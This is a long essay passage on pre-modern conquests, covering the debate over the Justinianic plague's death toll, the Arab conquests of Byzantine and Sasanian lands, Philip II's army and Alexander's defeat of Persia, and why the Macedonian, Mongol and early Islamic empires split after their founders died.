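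Theophanes says that shortly before the invasion, a Byzantine official refused to pay the Arabs who guarded the desert roads, telling them that the emperor could barely pay his soldiers, let alone dogs. He says they then went over to the Muslims and guided them to Gaza. Theophanes wrote almost two centuries later, but Thomas the Presbyter's much earlier report of a Byzantine defeat near Gaza in 634 fits his account.

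### How deadly was the plague?

The plague reached the Egyptian port of Pelusium in 541 and Constantinople the next year, under the emperor Justinian. About seventeen more waves followed before 750. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* gives the high estimates of the death toll as a quarter to half of the Eastern Roman (Byzantine) Empire's population, or 15 to 100 million people. The figure of 100 million can't be right for that empire alone, since most estimates of the whole Roman Empire's peak population are lower.

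If losses were anywhere near a quarter, we should see signs of them in how much people built, wrote and farmed. *The Justinianic Plague* (Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2019) looked for such signs by comparing the years before and after 541. Mordechai's summary, *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity?* (2020), reports that inscriptions, papyri and coins continued in similar quantities. Cereal pollen in lake mud didn't fall, so farmers were apparently growing as much grain as before. Graves with several bodies became more common, but this trend had started well before the plague. Most texts that mention an outbreak give it only a few words. The team concluded that some cities suffered badly and many others escaped.

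The Cambridge historian Peter Sarris replied in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021). He considers word counts a poor guide to what ancient writers thought important, and gives more weight to the fact that Procopius interrupted a long history of Justinian's wars to describe the plague in Constantinople. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of his article, Sarris also drew different conclusions from the laws and coins by looking at what the laws ordered and how much the coins weighed. In March 542 Justinian issued a law to support the bankers that mentioned death all around. In 544 he tried to stop workers from demanding higher wages. His government also minted lighter gold coins, the first such reduction since the fourth century.

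The wage law is good evidence that workers had become scarce, though it doesn't show how scarce or whether the shortage lasted. The lighter coins are weaker evidence, because Justinian was also paying for wars in Italy and against Persia.

Ancient DNA has confirmed that the disease was plague, caused by the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*. Keller, Spyrou and colleagues studied genomes of the bacterium from Western European graves in *Ancient Yersinia pestis genomes from across Western Europe reveal early diversification* (2019). But Hendrik Poinar, one of Mordechai's co-authors, warned in Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn’t that bad, say researchers* (2019) that finding the bacterium "does not in itself mean catastrophe".

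Until 2025 nobody had recovered such DNA from the eastern Mediterranean, where the written accounts place the start of the pandemic. Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues (2025) found it at Jerash in Jordan, in a mass grave under the seats of an old racetrack, and reported it in *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic*. Excavators had discovered about 150 adults and 80 children there in 1993. The geneticists could get only loose teeth and two ribs, but they sequenced the bacterium from five people. The five genomes differed by at most one letter of genetic code in a million, so one strain had probably killed all five in a single outbreak. In a later study, the same group concluded that hundreds of bodies went into the grave within days, according to the University of South Florida's *USF team publishes new paper on human impact of ancient scourge*.

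This find is important because sceptics could previously point out that no such grave was known in the region. It doesn't support the highest death tolls, though. The Independent's *Human remains from ancient mass grave reveal how people responded* puts the dead at about 1.5 percent of a city that had 15,000 people at its height. That is a minimum, since other victims may lie elsewhere. Antena 3's Romanian news report *O groapă comună din Iordania oferă „o perspectivă rară* reports that the study's leader, Rays Jiang, said that whether society or its institutions collapsed was a separate question.

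The date of the outbreak is uncertain too. WYSU's *Unlocking the secrets of an ancient plague* (2026) puts it in the middle of the seventh century, but Adapa and colleagues give a range of about 550 to 660, so the victims could have died decades before the Arab invasion or just after it. Excavators at İznik in northwestern Turkey have also announced the earliest evidence of plague in Anatolia, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Early plague evidence found at İznik Roman necropolis* doesn't date that outbreak.

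| Evidence | What it can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chronicles and letters | When and where people noticed an outbreak | Places with no surviving writers; reliable death counts |
| Dated laws, papyri, coins and inscriptions | Whether government, trade and building carried on | Deaths among people who left no records |
| Cereal pollen | Whether farmers kept growing grain near a lake | Losses that lasted only a few years; survivors farming more land each |
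| Mass graves | The minimum number of dead in one place | Victims whose families buried them normally |
| Plague DNA | Which disease a person had, and how closely the strains were related | How many people died |

None of this establishes how many people Byzantium had in 634. At an invented growth rate of 0.3 percent a year, its population would have recovered by about 640 if it had lost a quarter of its people by 544, and in the 770s if it had lost half. Later outbreaks would have delayed the recovery in either case. Still, both empires could raise armies for 26 years of war after 602, so the first waves of plague had not left them helpless.

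Two later outbreaks came closer to the conquests. One struck Persia in 627 and 628 and may have killed Kavad II, whose death helped start the succession crisis. The other broke out around 639 at Amwas (Emmaus) in Palestine, after the Muslims had conquered most of Syria, so it can't have caused the Byzantine defeat. It killed their commander there, Abu Ubayda, along with his successor and reportedly thousands of soldiers, and it hurt the Muslims at least as much as the people they had conquered. Mordechai found hardly any evidence for seventh-century outbreaks in general, so their effect on the population remains unknown.

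### Yarmuk and al-Qadisiyya

The Muslims took Damascus in about 635. Heraclius then sent a large army to recover Syria, with Armenians under the general Vahan and Ghassanid Arabs among its troops. The Muslims gave up Damascus and fell back to the ravines around the river Yarmuk, east of the Sea of Galilee, where the armies faced each other for weeks. Theophanes says that Vahan's men mutinied and proclaimed him emperor. In the final battle the Muslims apparently cut the main line of retreat, and many Byzantines died trying to escape through the ravines. Heraclius didn't send another army of that size, and pulled back behind the Taurus mountains, on the southern edge of Anatolia.

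The Battle of the Yarmuk is usually dated to August 636. Sayf ibn Umar, an eighth-century collector of conquest stories, puts it two years earlier, but there is also a Syriac note, probably written by a contemporary, on a blank page of a Gospel book. The note is badly damaged, but it seems to record a Byzantine defeat near Gabitha, close to the Yarmuk, on 20 August 636, with about 50,000 dead. That number is probably a guess. Many recent estimates put the whole Byzantine army at 15,000 to 40,000 men, so the two armies may have been about equal in size.

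The battle of al-Qadisiyya is harder to date. The Arabic histories place it anywhere from 635 to 637 and say that Muslim troops from Syria arrived during the fighting, so its date depends partly on the order of events in Syria. The Persian commander, Rustam, died in the battle and his army broke up. The Armenian bishop Sebeos puts the Persian army at 80,000 men. The total was probably far lower, because he also says that two Armenian princes brought only 3,000 and 1,000, and he was better placed to know those numbers.

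Persia's nobles raised another army, which lost at Jalula, northeast of Ctesiphon, and then another, which lost at Nihavand in 642. The state was therefore not completely exhausted, though each new army depended more on what the regional lords would supply.

### Did the Parthian nobles desert the king?

The Parthians ruled Iran until the Sasanian dynasty overthrew them in the third century. In *Decline and Fall of the Sasanian Empire* (2008), Parvaneh Pourshariati argues that the great Parthian families kept their power. In her view, the empire was a confederation in which the Sasanians reigned and the Parthian families provided much of the army and governed large regions. Khosrow II tried to rule without them, and they abandoned him. Pourshariati thinks the break-up of this partnership explains both the defeat of 628 and the Arab conquest.

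Some events fit well with Pourshariati's argument that the Parthian families deserted the Sasanian dynasty. Shahrbaraz belonged to the Mihran, a Parthian family, and his army stayed out of the fighting while Heraclius marched on Khosrow's capital. After the conquest, Parthian families made treaties with the Arabs and kept power in Tabaristan, south of the Caspian Sea, until the eighth century. But Pourshariati also places Rustam in a Parthian family, and he died fighting for Yazdegerd. The families don't seem to have deserted all at once. Some fought for the dynasty until its defeats made a separate peace more attractive.

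Pourshariati's chronology is more doubtful. Relying heavily on Sayf, she moves the conquest of Iraq back to 628–632. Muhammad would have been alive for nearly all of it, and the usual account, in which Abu Bakr first subdued Arabia and then attacked Persia, would be wrong. Noëmie Lucas, who reviewed the 2017 reissue of the book, admires its originality and its use of seals and coins as well as texts. Lucas also reports that three earlier reviewers thought Pourshariati sometimes put her theory ahead of the sources. One of her main sources is the *Shahnameh*, an epic poem from around the year 1000.

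In *A Critique of the Book Decline and Fall of the Sasanian Empire*, Khosrosani objects that the book neglects the last war with Byzantium and the damage to Iraq's irrigation. The complaint is fair, but these factors are compatible with the book's explanation, because a king who has lost his tax income can't reward the nobles whose soldiers he needs.

### Why Byzantium survived

The war had worn out both empires, but only Persia disappeared, partly because of geography. The Persian capital, Ctesiphon, stood in the plain of Iraq, less than 200 km from the battlefield of al-Qadisiyya, so Yazdegerd lost it and his richest province together. Constantinople was about 1,000 km from Syria by road and was protected by mountains, sea and very strong walls. Muslim armies raided Anatolia almost every year but usually went home for the winter.

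Iran had mountains too, and Yazdegerd spent more than a decade retreating through them, but unlike the Byzantine emperor he lacked a governing class that needed him. A Persian lord with his own land and cavalry could offer both to the Arabs and keep his position, as the governor of Marwarudh did in 652. Most Byzantine governors held office only because the emperor had appointed them, so they had less to bargain with. Armenia, where local princes had their own troops, changed sides more than once. Heraclius's family also kept the throne until the end of the century, despite quarrels over the succession.

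Byzantium was lucky as well. The Muslims' first civil war began in 656, when Mu'awiya, the governor of Syria, was preparing further attacks. He paid the emperor for a truce so that he could fight his Muslim rivals.

### How much exhaustion explains

The best evidence that Byzantine weakness mattered is that the Persians had already conquered the provinces the Muslims later took. Khosrow's armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt between 613 and 621, while the Byzantines were recovering from a civil war, and the Muslims took them between 634 and 642. Nobody thinks the Persians needed exceptional loyalty or a new religion to do this, so the Muslims may not have needed either to win there. Unlike the Persians, who lost the provinces when their government collapsed, the Muslims kept them through a civil war.

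Other neighbours gained much less from the empires' troubles. The Visigoths took the last Byzantine towns in Spain in the 620s, and Slavs settled in much of the Balkans. The comparison is imperfect because the two strongest neighbours were also weakened. The Avars faced revolts after failing to take Constantinople, and the Western Turks fell into civil war around 630.

The Arab raids on Syria between 611 and 614 are a better comparison. Syria was in chaos then too, but the raiders had no common government and conquered nothing.

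Exhaustion from the war of 602 to 628 between Byzantium and Persia may have helped the Muslims conquer Iraq, Syria and Egypt. Taxes from those provinces then paid for conquests in regions the war had not exhausted. Spain and the Indus valley had played no part in the war, and when the Muslims invaded them in 711, the caliphs had been collecting those taxes for about seventy years.

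## Philip II's army and Alexander's defeat of Persia

When Alexander invaded the Persian Empire in 334 BC, it had a full treasury and a large navy, and it had reconquered Egypt less than ten years earlier. It had not just worn itself out in a long war, as Byzantium and Sasanian Persia had before the Muslims attacked them. Alexander won with an army he had inherited from his father, Philip II, who had built it in a little over twenty years, starting with a kingdom close to collapse.

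### A kingdom close to collapse

Shortly before Philip took power in 359 BC, the Illyrians, Macedon's western neighbours, killed his brother, King Perdiccas III, in battle. About 4,000 other men died, according to Livius' *Philip II of Macedonia*. The Paeonians were raiding from the north, and Athens and a Thracian king each backed a rival for the throne. Key to Umbria's *Philip II of Macedonia* quotes the historian Peter Green, who counts five such rivals and thinks few experts of the time would have expected Philip to last more than six months.

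Philip bought off the Paeonians and the Thracian king. He also withdrew his garrison from Amphipolis, a city the Athenians wanted, and defeated the man they had sent to claim the Macedonian throne. This gave him about a year to prepare for the Illyrians.

Before Philip's reforms, the Macedonian army had good cavalry, which the nobles provided. Its infantry were mostly farmers who brought their own oxen and wagons when the king called them up in an emergency, according to Weapons and Warfare. Diodorus, a Greek historian of the first century BC, reports that Philip reorganised these men, gave them suitable weapons and drilled them constantly. He also credits Philip with inventing the Macedonian phalanx, a close-packed block of infantry, in imitation of the heroes at Troy.

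In 358 BC Philip marched against the Illyrian king Bardylis with 10,000 infantry and 600 cavalry. History of War's *Battle of the Erigon Valley/ Lyncus Plain, 358 BC* gives Bardylis almost the same numbers. The Illyrians formed a square and held out until the Macedonian cavalry attacked it from the side and rear. More than 7,000 of them reportedly died. Philip had had little time to train his army, and according to WorldHistory.us, much of the drilling probably came after this battle. If so, he was using infantry and cavalry together before his phalanx was fully trained.

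By the time of his death in 336, Philip had 24,000 infantry and 3,400 cavalry, according to HistoryNet.

### What Philip changed

Most Greek cities relied on hoplites, citizens who fought with a spear and a large shield and went home after the campaign. They had little training, as *The Army of Alexander the Great* points out, so their formations could do little except advance. Philip could keep soldiers in service all year because he had more money. In the 350s he took over the gold mines at Crenides, which he renamed Philippi. Diodorus, quoted by Key to Umbria, says the mines eventually brought him more than 1,000 talents a year (a talent was about 26 kg of silver). We don't know when ordinary Macedonian infantrymen began receiving regular pay, because there are no pay records from Philip's reign.

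The Athenian politician Demosthenes complained in 341 BC that Philip campaigned in winter as well as summer, and that he led cavalry, archers and mercenaries as well as a phalanx. Ten years earlier, Demosthenes had complained that Athenian expeditions always arrived too late. Athens had to debate and fund each expedition, while Philip could just give an order. Demosthenes was trying to frighten his fellow citizens into action, but they would have known his claim was false if Philip had gone home every autumn.

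The phalanx's weapon was the sarissa, a pike 5.8 m long and weighing about 4 kg, according to an essay on the Macedonian phalanx in *Collections*. Theophrastus, around 300 BC, gives its length as 12 cubits, and Polybius, in the second century BC, gives 14. Some historians concluded that the pike had grown longer, but Peter Connolly, who built and tested replicas, argued that the two men used different cubits. Twelve cubits of 48.7 cm and fourteen of 41.7 cm both come to 5.84 m.

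A soldier held the pike about 1.6 m from its back end, which left about 4.2 m in front of his leading hand. The ranks stood 90 cm apart, so the pike of a man in the fifth rank reached 0.6 m beyond the front rank (4.2 − 4 × 0.9), and an enemy had to get past five rows of points. A single pikeman was nearly helpless once an enemy got past his point. Connolly's volunteers could manoeuvre easily with their pikes upright and could even charge at a run. With the pikes levelled, they could go forward but not turn.

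The rest of the equipment was cheaper than a hoplite's. Because a man needed both hands for the pike, he carried a smaller shield on a strap, and his body armour was probably cloth. This let Philip equip farmers who could not have afforded a hoplite's bronze. He needed many junior officers to keep them in formation. A later Greek manual describes files of sixteen men, five of whom had some kind of command. The manual's author was a philosopher and may have described the system as tidier than it was, but according to *Collections* the outline is right.

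Philip used the phalanx mainly to hold the enemy in place. The Companions, his heavy cavalry, then charged in a wedge at any weak point, as *Macedonian phalanx* describes. The hypaspists, more mobile infantry, stood between the two and kept the slow phalanx connected to the fast cavalry, according to Weapons and Warfare. Archers, slingers and javelin men protected the edges. At Chaeronea in 338 BC, Philip's right wing pretended to retreat, and the Athenians followed. Their pursuit opened a gap between them and the Thebans, and Alexander charged through it, according to Livius' *Diodorus on the battle of Chaeronea*.

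Some of these ideas came from elsewhere. As a boy, Philip had been a hostage in Thebes, whose general Epaminondas won battles by attacking with one wing and holding back the other. The historian N. G. L. Hammond thinks Philip was old enough to understand why this worked. Jason, the ruler of Pherae in Thessaly, had kept several thousand well-drilled mercenaries until an assassin killed him in 370. A thesis on Philip by Bellshaw (2020) describes combined forces, professional soldiers and siege warfare as developments already under way in Greece before his reign.

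Philip also got rid of most of the army's carts and servants. *The Macedonian Art of Warfare* reports that he allowed one pack animal for every fifty soldiers. The Roman writer Frontinus says that each group of ten infantrymen could have one servant. Donald Engels, whose 1978 book is the standard study of Alexander's supplies, estimated that a man needed about 1.4 kg of grain a day. At that rate, 10,000 hoplites with a servant each would eat 28 tonnes a day. 10,000 of Philip's men with 1,000 servants would eat about 15 tonnes, so the same stores would last them almost twice as long.

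Frontinus also claims that the men carried thirty days' flour on their backs. Engels estimates that this would weigh 42 kg. Nobody could carry that for long along with a pike, a shield and a helmet, so either the ration was smaller or Frontinus exaggerated.

Philip employed siege engineers such as Polyidus of Thessaly. They probably developed the torsion catapult, which was powered by tightly twisted bundles of sinew or hair instead of a large bow. *The Macedonian Art of Warfare* credits it with throwing a 60-pound (27 kg) stone 400 yards (370 m). That is doubtful for Philip's reign, because the first clear reports of Macedonian stone-throwing catapults come from Alexander's sieges. Philip failed to take Perinthus and Byzantium in 340 despite his engineers.

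| Reform | Equipment or organization? | Could rivals copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Year-round service | Organization | Yes, if they could pay for it |
| Drill and many junior officers | Organization | Yes, but it took years |
| Sarissa | Equipment that needed drill | The pike quickly, the drill slowly |
| Infantry and cavalry fighting together | Organization | Only with good cavalry and one commander for both |
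| Fewer carts and servants | Organization | Yes, if the soldiers would accept carrying more |
| Torsion catapult | Equipment | Yes, by hiring engineers; Athens had some by about 330 BC |

The Persians tried to copy Macedonian equipment. According to Diodorus, Darius gave his men longer swords and spears before Gaugamela because he thought Alexander's weapons had given him an advantage at Issus. Darius had less than two years to prepare, and his army lost again.

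The reforms also tied the nobles to the king. Their sons served at court as pages, waiting on Philip and guarding him while he slept. He could educate them and use them as hostages, much as Chinggis Khan used the sons of his commanders. When Philip took the city of Methone in 354, he divided its land among Macedonians. His marriage to Phila, from the ruling family of Elimea in western Macedon, probably helped him get that region's excellent cavalry.

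The units of Philip's phalanx came from particular regions, and only the hypaspists came from the whole kingdom. World History Encyclopedia's *Philip II of Macedon* therefore exaggerates when it describes the soldiers as loyal only to the king, not to a town or province. Like the early caliphs, Philip left local ties in place and gave people good reasons to serve him.

### How the parts worked together at Gaugamela

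At Gaugamela on 1 October 331 BC, Alexander had about 40,000 infantry and 7,000 cavalry, according to Arrian. Darius had more cavalry and a much longer line. He had chosen an open plain and levelled part of it for chariots with blades on their wheels.

Alexander placed the Companions on the right, then the hypaspists, then the phalanx. His father's old general Parmenion commanded the left, with the excellent cavalry of Thessaly, which Philip had won over as an ally. Because the Persians were likely to ride around both ends of the line, Alexander put extra troops at an angle at each end and kept a second line of infantry behind the phalanx, ready to turn and face an attack from behind.

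Alexander advanced diagonally to the right and held his left back, as Epaminondas might have done. Darius saw that the Macedonians would soon be off the ground he had prepared, and sent cavalry around their right to stop them. Alexander sent small groups of horsemen against this cavalry, one after another, and the Persians kept adding men to the fight. When the chariots charged, javelin men killed many of the horses and drivers, and the infantry opened lanes to let the rest through.

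So many Persian horsemen had now moved to the edge of the battle that a gap opened near the centre. Alexander led the Companions into it, with the hypaspists and the nearest part of the phalanx beside them, and rode straight for Darius, who fled.

The Macedonian line had split as well. Two units on the left of the phalanx couldn't keep up with the advance without losing contact with the troops beside them. Persian and Indian horsemen rode through the gap and reached the baggage, where the second line of infantry drove them back. On the far left, the Persian commander Mazaeus pressed Parmenion so hard that Parmenion sent for help, according to Arrian. Alexander turned back, and about sixty Companions died in a fight with retreating Persian cavalry.

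The cavalry charge would have been useless if the left had collapsed first, and the left held out only because the phalanx and the Thessalians were both hard to break. A general with only pikemen or only good cavalry could not have fought this battle.

Arrian got this account from books by Alexander's officers, who had good reason to make the victory look planned. The one independent source is an astronomical diary that Babylonian scholars kept at the time. The tablet is damaged, but it records panic in the Persian camp almost two weeks before the battle and appears to report that the king's troops deserted him. If morale was already that bad, Alexander's tactics explain less of the victory than Arrian suggests.

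### From the Granicus to Persepolis

The table gives Arrian's figures for the Persian army in each of the three battles, with the range of most modern estimates. The modern figures are educated guesses based on the space available, the supplies an army could find and what historians consider plausible, because the ancient totals are too unreliable to use.

| Battle | Alexander's army | Persian army, according to Arrian | Persian army, modern estimates | What Alexander gained |
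|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granicus, 334 | under 40,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 to 40,000 | Western Anatolia |
| Issus, 333 | 30,000 to 40,000 | 600,000 | 25,000 to 100,000 | Syria and the way to Egypt |
| Gaugamela, 331 | 47,000 | over 1,000,000 | 50,000 to 120,000 | Babylonia and the main treasuries |

At the Granicus, Alexander faced only the satraps of Anatolia. Memnon, a Greek commander in Persian service, had advised them to burn the crops and retreat, since Alexander was short of food and money. They refused because the farms and houses were theirs. In the battle, the satrap Spithridates was about to strike Alexander from behind when the Macedonian officer Cleitus cut off the satrap's arm. Several leading Persians died, and afterwards the commander of Sardis, the main Persian centre in the region, surrendered the city with its treasury.

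Before Issus, Darius got behind Alexander and cut him off from his bases. But the armies met on a narrow coastal plain, where Darius could not use his larger numbers. The phalanx split as it crossed a river, and Darius's Greek mercenaries attacked the gap. About 120 prominent Macedonians died there, according to Arrian. The Persians lost because Alexander had meanwhile broken their left wing and turned towards Darius, who fled, leaving his mother, wife and children behind.

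Darius then offered Alexander all his land west of the Euphrates, 10,000 talents and a daughter in marriage. Alexander refused. While Darius raised another army, Alexander took Tyre and Egypt, which deprived the Persian navy of its bases.

Alexander captured the Persian treasuries within a few months of Gaugamela. Ancient writers report about 50,000 talents at Susa and 120,000 at Persepolis. Philip's mines at Philippi would have needed about 170 years to produce that total. These round numbers may be too high, but a treasure is much easier to count than an army. The treasurer at Persepolis reportedly wrote to urge Alexander to hurry before others looted it.

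### Mazaeus and the satraps who changed sides

After Gaugamela, Mazaeus took some of his troops to Babylon. The city had strong walls, and a long siege would have given Darius time to raise a third army. But when Alexander approached three weeks later, Mazaeus came out with his sons and surrendered. Alexander made him satrap of Babylonia, the first Persian to receive such an important province from him.

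Mazaeus had little to lose by surrendering. Darius had fled east and could no longer protect or reward him, while Alexander could give him one of the richest provinces in the empire. Mazaeus even issued silver coins there with his own name on them. Alexander put Macedonians in charge of the troops and the taxes, so Mazaeus could not easily have rebelled. The Babylonian diary also quotes a promise from Alexander to the people of the city that he would not enter their houses.

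Other satraps could see what Mazaeus had gained. Abulites surrendered Susa and kept his post. Ariobarzanes, satrap of the Persian homeland of Persis, instead blocked a mountain pass for about a month, until Alexander found a way around it. Alexander then let his soldiers plunder Persepolis and burned the palace.

Alexander gained so much by defeating Darius because the satraps answered to the king and already collected taxes, stored grain and maintained the roads. Engels showed how much this helped the Macedonian army, since officials who submitted before it arrived could have food waiting.

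Documents from Bactria, in today's northern Afghanistan, show how little the lower levels of administration changed under Alexander. Joseph Naveh and Shaul Shaked published them in 2012. One lists supplies for Bessus, the satrap who claimed the throne after Darius's murder. Another records barley issued in 324, the seventh year of Alexander's reign. Both are in Aramaic, the language of the Persian administration.

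### Was Persia already weak?

Greek writers of the fourth century BC often described Persia as rich, soft and ready to fall. Isocrates, an Athenian who urged Philip to invade, pointed to the Greek mercenaries who had marched to Babylonia in 401 to fight for a rebel prince and got home after he died. Xenophon, one of those mercenaries, wrote that the Persians had lost their old discipline and honesty. Many earlier modern historians repeated this view, citing the satraps' revolts of the 360s and the murders of two kings between 338 and 336.

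The French historian Pierre Briant challenged this view in *From Cyrus to Alexander*, first published in 1996, arguing that historians had mistaken Greek clichés for evidence. Egypt had broken away around 404, but Artaxerxes III crushed a revolt in Phoenicia and shortly afterwards, in about 343, reconquered Egypt with a large army and navy. The satraps who revolted in the 360s had failed to break up the empire. After Issus, Darius could still draw cavalry from as far away as Bactria and the Indian frontier.

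Persia's reconquest of Egypt is weaker evidence for Briant's argument than it first appears. It took sixty years and several failed invasions, and within a few years another rebel ruled at least part of the country. When Alexander arrived, the satrap surrendered without a fight because his predecessor had taken troops to Issus and died there. Still, a state that could reconquer a country that size was not falling apart.

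*Collections* attributes Persia's weakness to its army and leaders, arguing that Alexander's army "wasn't necessarily better, it just faced weaker opponents". Persian infantry had long relied heavily on archers, and pikes and shields stopped many arrows. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, May 9, 2025 (On Lighter Bows)* (2025) notes that ancient armies with large shields regularly marched straight up to archers, whose bows were probably weaker than medieval ones. Darius therefore needed Greek mercenaries to face the phalanx.

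But *Collections* also points out that Darius could lose one army after another and raise more, while Alexander had no real second force. He had left an army in Macedon under Antipater, but Antipater needed it to control Greece. One lost battle might have ended the invasion. By this measure Persia was the stronger state, despite its weaker army.

The Persian Empire of 334 BC is much better described as dependent on a single person than as weak. A weak empire can't collect its taxes or raise troops, and its provinces start to leave before anyone invades. An empire that depends on a single person can work well until he is beaten or killed, and then nobody else has the authority to organise resistance. Distant satraps sent troops to Gaugamela but began to negotiate for themselves afterwards.

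Even so, Darius's flight from Issus didn't bring the empire down. He still had Babylonia, the treasuries and time to raise another army, but after Gaugamela he had none of these. The satraps' loyalty seems to have depended less on Darius himself than on whether the king could reward and punish them. The empire had survived the murders of two kings just before his reign because another member of the royal family quickly took over each time. When Darius was murdered in 330, Alexander held his young son, and the murderers had no candidate whom all the satraps would accept.

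The Macedonians depended on one man at least as much. Alexander fought in the front rank and had no heir. Cleitus saved his life at the Granicus, and if Alexander had died there, the invasion would probably have ended in its first summer.

### The war in Bactria and Sogdia

Bessus had led the plot against Darius and now called himself King Artaxerxes. His province, Bactria, lay south of the river Oxus, and Sogdia lay north of it, around modern Samarkand. In spring 329 Alexander crossed the Hindu Kush, with snow still on the passes and little food. Bessus had burned the land in Alexander's path but then retreated over the Oxus, and most of his Bactrian cavalry went home. A Sogdian nobleman, Spitamenes, and his allies soon handed Bessus over.

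Alexander had captured the last man who claimed to be king, with the help of local leaders. Further west, that would probably have ended the war. But within weeks, people along the river Jaxartes, the northern frontier, killed the garrisons he had placed in their towns. He was building a new city there, and he had summoned the leading men to a meeting that they may have feared was a trap. Spitamenes joined the revolt and besieged the Macedonians in the citadel of Samarkand.

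Alexander stormed the rebel towns and sent about 2,400 men to relieve Samarkand. Spitamenes retreated, drew them towards the steppe, and surrounded them with his own horsemen and nomad allies. According to Arrian, only about 340 escaped. This was the worst defeat any of Alexander's forces suffered in the war against Persia and its satraps. Alexander then covered nearly 280 km in three days to catch Spitamenes, who had already gone. Spitamenes would not stand and fight, so the phalanx could not hold his men in place for the cavalry to attack.

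In 328 Alexander divided his army into five columns, which moved through Sogdia separately and took one fortified place after another. He built garrison posts and recruited local cavalry. Spitamenes kept raiding, with help from nomads beyond the frontier, until a Macedonian force defeated him late in the year. His nomad allies then killed him and sent his head to Alexander.

Even then, several lords held out in mountain fortresses. The defenders of the Sogdian Rock reportedly told Alexander to find soldiers with wings. About 300 of his men climbed the cliff above them at night with ropes and iron tent pegs, and about thirty fell to their deaths. The defenders surrendered when they saw the survivors at the top. Soon afterwards Alexander married Roxane, the daughter of Oxyartes, a local lord whose family had taken refuge on the rock. Oxyartes then persuaded the commander of another fortress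 to surrender.

The war in Bactria lasted so long because the lords there had their own fortresses and horsemen, and a beaten leader could escape to the steppe. It wasn't for lack of officials, since the Aramaic documents show that the region had a working administration. None of the lords could surrender for the others, so Alexander had to defeat them, bribe them or marry into their families one at a time. Conquering this small part of the empire took him about two years, half as long as he had taken to get from the Hellespont to Persepolis. When he set out for India in 327, he had to leave 10,000 infantry and 3,500 cavalry in Bactria. That was slightly more cavalry than Philip's whole army had when Philip died.

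## Why conquest empires split

After hearing that Alexander was dead, more than 20,000 of the Greek soldiers he had settled in Bactria and the neighbouring provinces set out for home. According to Diodorus, only fear of him had kept them there. Within about two years his generals were fighting one another. The Mongol Empire and the caliphate, however, both grew enormously after their founders died, so conquest empires do not always die with their founders.

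| Empire | Founder's death | End of political unity | Years between | A late successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macedonian | 323 BC | 321 BC, when the generals went to war | 2 | The Ptolemies ruled Egypt until 30 BC |
| Mongol | 1227 | 1260, when two brothers both became Great Khan | 33 | The khanate of Kazan lasted until 1552 |
| Islamic | 632 | 756, when Spain broke away for good | 124, with three civil wars | The Abbasids held the title of caliph in Baghdad until 1258 |

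By Taagepera's measurements, the Mongol Empire grew by almost half between 1227 and 1260, and the Muslims made nearly all their conquests outside Arabia after Muhammad's death.

### Alexander's missing heir

Alexander left a pregnant wife, Roxane, and a half-brother, Arrhidaeus, who had a mental disability and could not rule alone. The infantry at Babylon wanted Arrhidaeus as king at once, while the cavalry officers preferred to wait for the child. After nearly fighting each other, they agreed to have both as kings, with the general Perdiccas in charge. Perdiccas then divided the satrapies among the leading officers.

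Ptolemy, who received Egypt, also seized Alexander's body on its way to Macedon. Perdiccas invaded Egypt to subdue him but lost about 2,000 men trying to cross the Nile, and his own officers killed him. Alexander's mother had Arrhidaeus killed in 317, and the general Cassander had Roxane's son killed around 310. The wars continued until 281, when Seleucus, who held most of the Asian provinces, beat his last great rival. An exiled son of Ptolemy murdered Seleucus a few months later.

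Alexander's soldiers had followed him for over ten years, but they felt much less loyalty to his generals. The Silver Shields, a corps of his veteran infantry, fought for the general Eumenes. In one battle against his rival Antigonus, they beat the infantry facing them, but Antigonus's troops captured their baggage, including their families and savings. To get them back, the Silver Shields handed Eumenes over to Antigonus. By then Antigonus was collecting 11,000 talents a year, according to Diodorus, about eleven times what Philip's gold mines had brought in.

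The lack of a capable heir probably mattered most. Powerful generals also commanded armies when an assassin killed Philip in 336, but Alexander was an adult and the kingdom held together. Even after 323 the generals governed in the names of the two kings, and none took the title of king until 306, years after both had died. An adult heir might still have lost Egypt, but the army would have been less likely to desert him than it was to desert Perdiccas.

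### Mongol princes with their own countries

Steppe peoples had no fixed order of succession. In *The Mongols: Ecological and Social Perspectives* (1986), the historian Joseph Fletcher called their system "tanistry", after a Celtic custom. The throne was supposed to go to the ablest member of the ruling family, so brothers, sons, uncles and nephews could all claim it. A candidate proved his ability by winning over the other nobles or by defeating his rivals in war. The system tended to produce rulers who could fight and bargain, but it made a crisis likely whenever a ruler died.

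Chinggis Khan avoided a crisis by choosing an heir, his son Ögedei, whom his other sons accepted. After Ögedei died in 1241, almost five years passed before his son Güyük took the throne. Güyük died in 1248, apparently while marching against his cousin Batu. Batu then backed Möngke, who came from another branch of the family. Möngke became Great Khan in 1251 and killed or exiled many of the cousins who had opposed him. The Mongols had no Great Khan for about ten of the 32 years between the deaths of Chinggis and Möngke.

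Möngke died in 1259 without naming an heir. In 1260 one assembly elected his brother Kublai, who controlled northern China, and another elected their youngest brother, Ariq Böke, who held Mongolia. The appointed units and the guard had bound commanders to Chinggis Khan's family, but not to any one member of it. Kublai cut off grain shipments from northern China to Mongolia. Ariq Böke sent a cousin, Alghu, to collect supplies in Central Asia, but Alghu kept them and changed sides. Ariq Böke surrendered in 1264.

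Kublai's victory in the disputed succession did not reunite the Mongol empire. Berke, Batu's brother and successor on the Volga, had been fighting Hülegü of Iran since 1262, partly over the pastures and taxes of Azerbaijan. Kaidu, a grandson of Ögedei, fought Kublai and his successor from 1268 to 1301. These princes had their own armies and taxpayers, which mattered more than the lack of a succession rule.

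Ottoman princes also fought each other for the throne, but the winner usually killed his brothers and took the whole state. A Mongol prince who lost such a contest, or stayed out of it, often still had a country of his own. According to Taagepera, the Ottoman Empire stayed above half its maximum size for 390 years.

### Civil wars among the Muslims

Muhammad left no son. Sunni Muslims hold that he named no successor, while Shi'is believe he chose his cousin and son-in-law Ali. The first three caliphs came to power in three different ways: a meeting in Medina acclaimed Abu Bakr, Abu Bakr appointed Umar, and a council of six chose Uthman.

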